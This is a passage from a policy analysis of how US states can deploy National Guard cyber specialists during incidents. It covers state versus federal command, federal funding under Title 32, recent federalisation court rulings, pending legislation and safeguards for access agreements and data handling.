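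That comparison assumes someone at each site can do the hands-on work. Chris Hughes, whom McLaughlin interviewed, is one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont. During an attack he might have to run the plant by hand, leaving him little time to read error messages to a soldier over the phone.

Disconnecting a network also shuts out remote responders. In the water attacks, some controllers dropped off the network when the attackers changed the devices' addresses, so someone had to deal with them on site. CISA told utilities to take controllers off the public internet and route any remote access through a secure gateway. A town without a gateway shouldn't improvise one during an attack, because a hurried remote connection could let the intruder back in.

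Another way to reach many small utilities is through the companies that already look after their technology. Project Franklin, a pilot that brings volunteer experts to rural water utilities, is planning a Water Watch Center that would distribute help through such companies. If one company serves 50 utilities, a Guard specialist could send it one set of instructions and have its technicians make the changes. The FBI and EPA warn that when a supplier's customers have similar network setups, an attack that works on one can also work on others, so the company would need to be checked first.

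Project Franklin's partners are also working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to defend water systems during an attack. The agents could in principle act at 200 plants at once, but they are still at the research stage. The volunteer scheme is further along, though its organiser, Jake Braun, told McLaughlin it would need federal funding to reach the whole country.

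## Whether state command keeps the federal military out

A governor who finds enough specialists still has to keep command of them. Much of the Guard's appeal is that a state can use soldiers without federal militarisation, in which the federal armed forces take over a response that civilian or state authorities would otherwise run. This has worked in ordinary cyber call-ups, but it is less certain to work in a national emergency, when the president may want the same people.

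### The case for state command

On state active duty, the governor commands and the state pays, without federal approval. Courts have treated this duty as clearly separate from federal service. Dugas cites a 2020 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Guard members serve only as state militia until they are formally called into federal service. Wright (2026), a retired Navy lawyer, explains in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Issued an Important Memorandum on 3/23/2026* that the federal code of military justice doesn't apply to Guard members on state duty either.

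Past cases support the legal argument. Civilian technology offices led the work in Colorado, Louisiana and Texas, and the mayor led it in St. Paul. Federal help in those cases came mainly from civilian agencies such as the FBI. No public account appears to describe a president federalising a Guard team during a state's cyber response.

But none of those attacks gave a president much reason to want the team. A governor who calls up the Guard first also does not remove any legal authority the president has to send active-duty troops. In practice, though, a county that already has enough help is less likely to need federal forces.

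The federal government could still gain control through funding, a change in the team's legal status, or a proposed law that would make such changes easier.

### Federal money under section 502(f)

States with tight security budgets would like the federal government to pay for a long call-up. Section 502 of Title 32 mainly covers Guard members' regular drills and annual training, but subsection (f) also lets the federal government pay them for "training or other duty" while the governor keeps command.

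The scope of "other duty" is unsettled. Dugas calls the subsection arguably the most ambiguous authority in Title 32, and therefore the most permissive. It includes support for operations that the president or the secretary of defense requests, so the federal government can propose a mission and pay for it without taking command.

The Pentagon has read "other duty" broadly for some missions. In a memorandum of March 23, 2026, which Wright reproduces in full, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed five kinds of mission that Guard members were performing under section 502(f): support for immigration enforcement, support on the southern border, the task force in Washington, DC, the task force in Memphis, and work against drug trafficking. The list did not include helping states after cyberattacks. Hegseth was deciding which benefits the members qualified for, so the memorandum did not create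 the missions.

The Pentagon has been much stricter about cyber help. The unpublished memorandum that Forscey and Ruiz described in 2019 covers help that Guard members give to civilians as a by-product of military training. Under rules like these, a unit might get approval to check a town's network as practice, but spending two weeks rebuilding its servers would be hard to present as training.

Forscey and Ruiz saw the memorandum as a compromise. Some officials feared that states would use up money meant to prepare soldiers for federal missions. Others wanted that money for local cybersecurity, which had been short of funds for years. One assistant adjutant general disliked the strict approval process but welcomed the memorandum because it formally recognised the Guard's domestic cyber role. The Pentagon may have changed the rules since then.

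A governor can also ask for federal money under the part of Title 32 that covers "homeland defense activities". The secretary of defense decides whether the infrastructure at risk is critical to national security. A power grid might qualify, but a county benefits database probably would not. The definition also requires "a threat or aggression against the United States", which fits a foreign attack better than an AI agent that misread its instructions. In the defense act for fiscal year 2021, Congress told the Pentagon to clarify when a cyber response would qualify, but Dugas had found no public answer by early 2022.

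The newest argument for a broader reading comes from David Schroeder, who directs national security initiatives at the University of Wisconsin. For his doctoral dissertation at Dakota State University, *Utilization of National Guard Cyber Forces in Title 32 Status* (2026), he examined the law, Pentagon policy and military doctrine, surveyed practitioners and carried out a case study. He concluded that few laws or policies prevent Guard members in Title 32 status from supporting the military's cyber missions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Study Highlights Untapped Potential of National Guard in Cyber Missions*. They are not allowed to attack a foreign adversary in that status, but he said much of the hesitation over defensive work comes from unclear rules rather than a ban.

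Schroeder's example is a Wisconsin Guard programme that has run since 2021. It follows an older arrangement in which Guard intelligence soldiers spend their drill weekends writing real reports for military commands instead of practice ones. Members of the cyber programme likewise spend theirs doing real cyber work for a federal customer. This gives them experience, and Schroeder thinks it also helps the Guard recruit and keep them.

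The main difficulty for a governor is that Schroeder was mostly asking what the Guard could do for the federal military, though he names state-led incident response as one near-term use of Title 32. A broader reading of Title 32 could bring a governor federal money for helping counties, or it could give federal customers more of the specialists' time. If it did the latter, the governor would keep formal command while the federal customers chose the work.

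Accepting federal money does not legally mean giving up state control. Dugas cites a 1999 federal appeals decision that a Guard member's status depends on who commands, regardless of who pays. By late September 2026, governors of eleven states had used that command to withdraw their troops from the federally funded deployment in Washington, DC, as Brown (2026) reports in *Nearly 3,000 Guard Troops Remain in D.C. as Louisiana Sends More*. After the November elections, a member of the city's council asked five incoming governors to bring home another 628 troops, as Blair (2026) reports in *Brooke Pinto calls on 5 incoming governors to withdraw 628 National Guard*.

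If federal funds pay for a state's entire cyber response, a governor who rejects the federal government's conditions may have to send the team home. A modest state fund would let the governor refuse the conditions and keep the team working. At an assumed $400 per person per day, ten specialists would cost $56,000 for two weeks.

Section 502(f) also raises a civil liberties concern. In 2020, Guard units from eleven states joined the response to protests in Washington, DC. The law professor Steve Vladeck warned that the subsection could become a "backdoor" around the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of federal soldiers in law enforcement. He argued that either the subsection lets a president bring any state's Guard to the capital for any federal purpose, or those units were there illegally.

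A similar problem could arise in cyber work if a federal agency asked a willing governor for a Title 32 team to search a school district's network for suspects. The soldiers would do federal work for federal pay, but many lawyers would consider them exempt from the Act because the governor still commanded them.

### How a president could take over a team

If the president orders four Guard members into federal service when they are halfway through restoring a county's benefits server, a federal commander could leave them in the county, send them to defend a military network, or assign them elsewhere.

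A switch to federal command would affect the county even if the soldiers kept working there. The county's access agreement was with the state, so it would need to decide whether the soldiers could stay on its network. The Posse Comitatus Act would now clearly apply to them. If they left, the IT director might not know which accounts they had disabled or which backup they had been checking.

The governor would have no general veto over a federal call-up. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) that the federal government can train and deploy Guard units for national purposes without a governor's consent (Humpal, *Command Responsibility at Home*, 2026). The president still needs a law that authorises the particular call-up.

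In 2025, President Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10. Somin (2026) sets out its conditions in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*. The president may use it when:

1. a foreign nation has invaded the United States or threatens to;
2. there is a rebellion against the federal government, or a danger of one;
3. the president cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces".

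The table summarises the main disputes, using Somin, Humpal, Blair and the Supreme Court's order on Chicago.

| Place | Deployment | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Trump federalised California Guard members in June 2025 during protests against immigration enforcement | The Ninth Circuit ruled in October 2026 that this was probably illegal; the deployment had already ended |
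| Chicago | Trump federalised 300 Illinois Guard members in October 2025 and sent federalised Texas members the next day | The Supreme Court refused in December 2025 to lift a lower court's block |
| Portland, Oregon | The administration tried to deploy the Guard in autumn 2025 | A federal judge later permanently barred the deployment |
| Washington, DC | State Guard members serve in Title 32 status, which is not federalisation | The deployment continued in November 2026 while an appeals court considered the president's power |

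The Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government argued that the phrase meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, so the president could call the Guard when those officers could not cope. The court concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military.

That makes the third condition much harder to meet. The president must be unable to enforce the law with the military, a test that makes sense only where the military could legally enforce it. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military from doing so, so the president first needs an exception. The government had not identified one that applied in Illinois. It relied on the president's power to protect federal staff and property, but also maintained that protecting them did not count as executing the laws.

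Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reports a six-to-three vote. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the majority had relied on an argument Illinois had given up in the lower courts. The order was preliminary and did not finally settle what the statute means, though Kavanaugh expected lower courts to follow it in similar cases.

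In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit at first let the Los Angeles federalisation stand, siding with the president over a district judge who had found, in a temporary order, that none of the three conditions existed. On October 23, 2026, a divided panel of the court upheld an injunction against the deployment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*.

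The appeals court also rejected the claim that there had been a rebellion in Los Angeles. It found that this was not even a plausible assessment within a "range of honest judgment" (quoted by the California governor's office in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). Somin notes that the ruling lets courts review such decisions and gives the president only limited deference. The Supreme Court had left open whether courts can review the president's findings. No further appeal appears to have been reported yet.

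These rulings help governors, but they came slowly, and a cyber team is usually needed for only about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled 80 days after Trump federalised the Illinois Guard members. During part of that time, an appeals court let him keep them in federal service but not deploy them, so neither he nor the governor could use them. The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling came 16 months after the Los Angeles call-up.

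The Chicago and Los Angeles rulings concern protests and immigration enforcement, and a president who wanted a cyber team could use a different law. Dugas describes a provision that lets the military services order Guard units to active duty for up to 365 days for preplanned missions. US Cyber Command could benefit from such an order. Because the services plan these missions ahead, a governor should usually get some warning, but those rulings would give the governor little basis for stopping the order.

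Dugas notes that Pentagon guidance also allows for federalising the Guard in "extreme circumstances" to put military cyber defence under one command. A national AI crisis might qualify. If a foreign government used AI agents to attack power companies in twenty states, the president could reasonably want some of the best Guard teams to protect military bases that depended on those companies. A governor whose benefits office had been hacked would have a weaker claim to those teams.

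Restricting federalisation could even make a president more likely to deploy active-duty troops. Kavanaugh warned that a president who cannot use the Guard may send the regular military to protect federal property instead. He also noted that the order did not address the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the military against rebellion and serious obstruction of the law.

If federal troops do join a response, a dual-status commander can lead both the state and federal forces through separate chains of command. The secretary of defense must authorise this and the governor must consent. The arrangement could keep the two forces from duplicating work while the governor retains command of the state's members. But Dugas found no public example of a dual-status commander in a cyber incident, and in one cyber exercise, federal auditors found poor coordination with forces outside the commander's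 control.

### An easier route into federal service

NGAUS, the Guard's lobby group, wants Congress to pass the National Guard Cyber Integration and Readiness Act, which would create a standard process for moving cyber specialists from Title 32 to Title 10 status. Supporters argue that the current process is too slow for cyberattacks and that specialists need regular federal work to keep their qualifications.

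NGAUS also lists a draft resolution in which its Wisconsin members request much the same thing and stress the joint qualifications that military cyber jobs require. If specialists can take federal courses without weeks of paperwork, the state may have better-trained responders in its next emergency. The governor would also benefit if more interesting work kept members in the Guard.

In May 2026, NGAUS was still asking members of Congress to introduce the proposal as a bill, and none appears to have done so since. NGAUS promises that the proposal would preserve the governor's authority, but nobody can check that without the text of a bill.

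The wording on consent would matter most. Congress could require the governor's agreement each time the Pentagon moves Guard members to federal duty, or exempt anyone already working on a state emergency. If the Pentagon only had to notify the governor, a faster process would mainly help it take people sooner. A useful compromise would require consent for routine missions and training, and let the president override a refusal only in a declared national emergency.

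Some Guard officials have similar worries about closer federal involvement. *Congress Eyes New Cyber and Communications Powers for the National Guard* (2025) reports that they privately fear it could blur who is in command and make states slower to respond. The officials are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common the concern is.

Other lawmakers have proposed the National Guard Cybersecurity Support Act, which would let governors decide when to deploy the Guard against cyberattacks, according to Army Times' *Bill seeks to bolster National Guard's role in cyber response*. One sponsor, Representative Andy Kim, argued that governors could not act fast enough, NGAUS reports. Governors could already use state active duty, so the main benefit would be easier access to federal pay. The Senate version added cybersecurity to the duties listed in section 502(f), but Dugas points out that the Pentagon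 would still decide whether to reimburse a state.

Congress was still asking basic questions in 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that senators wanted the Pentagon to find out which legal authorities would make the best use of part-time cyber forces. A House amendment called for a study of how the Guard, federal agencies, states and companies coordinate during cyber incidents (House Rules Committee, 2025). Either study could help lawmakers decide, before they write a new law, whether slow paperwork is the main obstacle.

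### Training for civil unrest

The federal government can influence a state's Guard without taking it out of the governor's command. In August 2025, the National Guard Bureau told each state to set up a quick reaction force for civil disturbances, with standard equipment, training and response times. Humpal, an Air Force officer who teaches at the Air Force Academy, argues that such standards can gradually change what a state's Guard is ready to do. The Guard may then give less attention to wildfires, medical emergencies and cyberattacks.

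The risk to cyber teams comes from their limited training time. A part-time member usually trains one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 39 days, so a five-day course on crowd control would take about an eighth of that. A specialist who also has to learn how to save an AI agent's instructions and transcripts could not easily spare those days.

However, there is no published evidence that states have assigned many cyber specialists to the reaction forces. An adjutant general would be foolish to assign riot duty to the only person who can read an AI agent's logs. Cyber training has also continued, and Ramirez-Rodriguez reports that the Cyber Shield exercise took place almost a year after the directive, with participants from 23 partner nations. Individual states may still be training less, since an annual exercise reaches only some of their members.

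Supporters of the reaction forces also have a good argument, which Humpal accepts, that common training and equipment could help a governor respond faster to a riot or mass violence. Soldiers who have practised together are also less likely to improvise badly. Humpal describes how conflicting instructions slowed the Guard's response to the 2020 unrest in Minneapolis and put civilians and soldiers at greater risk.

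A state can have a reaction force and still preserve time for cyber training. The governor could guarantee a minimum number of training days for cyber response and keep the state's few cyber specialists off the reaction force. The adjutant general could tell the legislature each year how many days the cyber unit trained, so that legislators would know of any decline before the next emergency.

### Misuse under a governor's command

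State control doesn't prevent misuse of the Guard. Governors can order Guard members to help enforce the law, and the Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict members who are on state active duty. A governor might tell a team restoring a university's email to identify the organisers of a protest. Another might ask a team working on a benefits database for names to use in immigration enforcement. The soldiers would already have access to the files, so an improper search could take minutes.

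Large Guard deployments can also become routine. Slayton (2026) reports in *National Guard ends eight-month deployment to New Orleans* that up to 350 Louisiana Guard members patrolled the city's French Quarter during a deployment that ended in August 2026. This isn't evidence of misuse, but it shows that a state's own soldiers can spend months on a city's streets.

The Guard's defenders can reply that civilians, such as state IT workers or private contractors, could also search the same data for political reasons. Guard members have a clear chain of command, and a state's military code may let it punish them for misuse. No public account of a cyber call-up appears to report a team using its access for surveillance.

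This is a good reason to apply the same data rules to every responder. A clear chain of command is less reassuring when the improper order comes from the governor, because it makes the order easier to carry out. Some limits therefore need to be in state law or in the contract with the system's owner, where the governor can't cancel them alone.

### Safeguards to write before an incident

A state could prepare templates for an order and an access agreement, then fill in the names when an incident occurs. The table lists suggested terms for both, with an assessment of whether they would still help if the president federalised the team.

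| Safeguard | What the state could write | After federalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian lead | A named official decides which systems to restore first and when to contact the AI developer | The official still runs the network, but a federal officer commands the soldiers |
| Owner's consent | The owner can withdraw access at any time, and permission ends when a member leaves state command | The owner can close the accounts and decide whether to offer new terms |
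| Limits on data | Members copy only what recovery requires and store it on the owner's equipment | Files on the owner's equipment stay there |
| No law enforcement | Members may not search for suspects, check immigration status or monitor political activity | The Posse Comitatus Act applies, though it has exceptions |
| End date | The mission ends after 14 days unless the governor renews it and publishes the reason | The state's date does not bind the president |

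A civilian lead is already normal, so naming one in the order should meet little resistance. Doing so would settle who decides when two responders disagree. For example, the Guard's captain might want to keep an AI agent running for another hour to see what it does, while the benefits director wants it shut off immediately. The civilian lead would decide, and the captain would still give the soldiers their orders.

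Several owners may share a system, and the access agreement should cover all of them. If a county uses a company's servers to process state benefits, for example, the agreement should cover the county, the company and the state. Making permission last only while the team is under state command would also give the county a chance to object before a federalised team continued. Soldiers could no longer treat the county's original consent as permission to stay, although this condition would not block a court order or every other federal power.

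The hardest choice about data is between deleting private records and saving evidence. The owner could keep one sealed copy for investigators, with a log of everyone who opens it. The Guard would delete its working copies when the mission ended. If a team used an AI tool to sort the files, the same limits should cover the tool and anything it stored.

Soldiers barred from law enforcement should still report evidence of a crime. If they found stolen passwords or signs of who attacked the county, they would preserve them and tell the civilian lead, who would call the police or the FBI. They would not search unrelated files for more suspects. A clear rule would also help in an AI incident, where it may take days to learn whether a person committed a crime or an AI agent made a mistake.

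An end date would prevent a technical mission from continuing out of habit. A year into the Guard's deployment in Washington, DC, Lonsdorf (2026) reported in *A year in, thousands of armed troops have quietly become a fixture* that the government had extended it to January 2029, at an expected cost in the billions. The troops there were getting more patrol cars, boats and Humvees to assist police in November 2026, according to *Hegseth adds more Humvees, patrol cards and boats to DC Guard mission* (Nieberg, 2026). A 14-day limit would suit many cyber call-ups, though the 17-day mission in St. Paul would have needed one renewal.

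No state rule can stop a lawful federal order, so the state also needs people the president can't call into federal service. Humpal recommends a small state defence force for jobs such as cyber assistance, because federal law lets states create these forces and the president cannot federalise them. The state could also use its civilian IT staff or a volunteer corps. At the end of each day, the Guard team should give the civilian lead its passwords, a list of every change it has made and the name of the next machine to restore, so that others can take over if the Guard is federalised.
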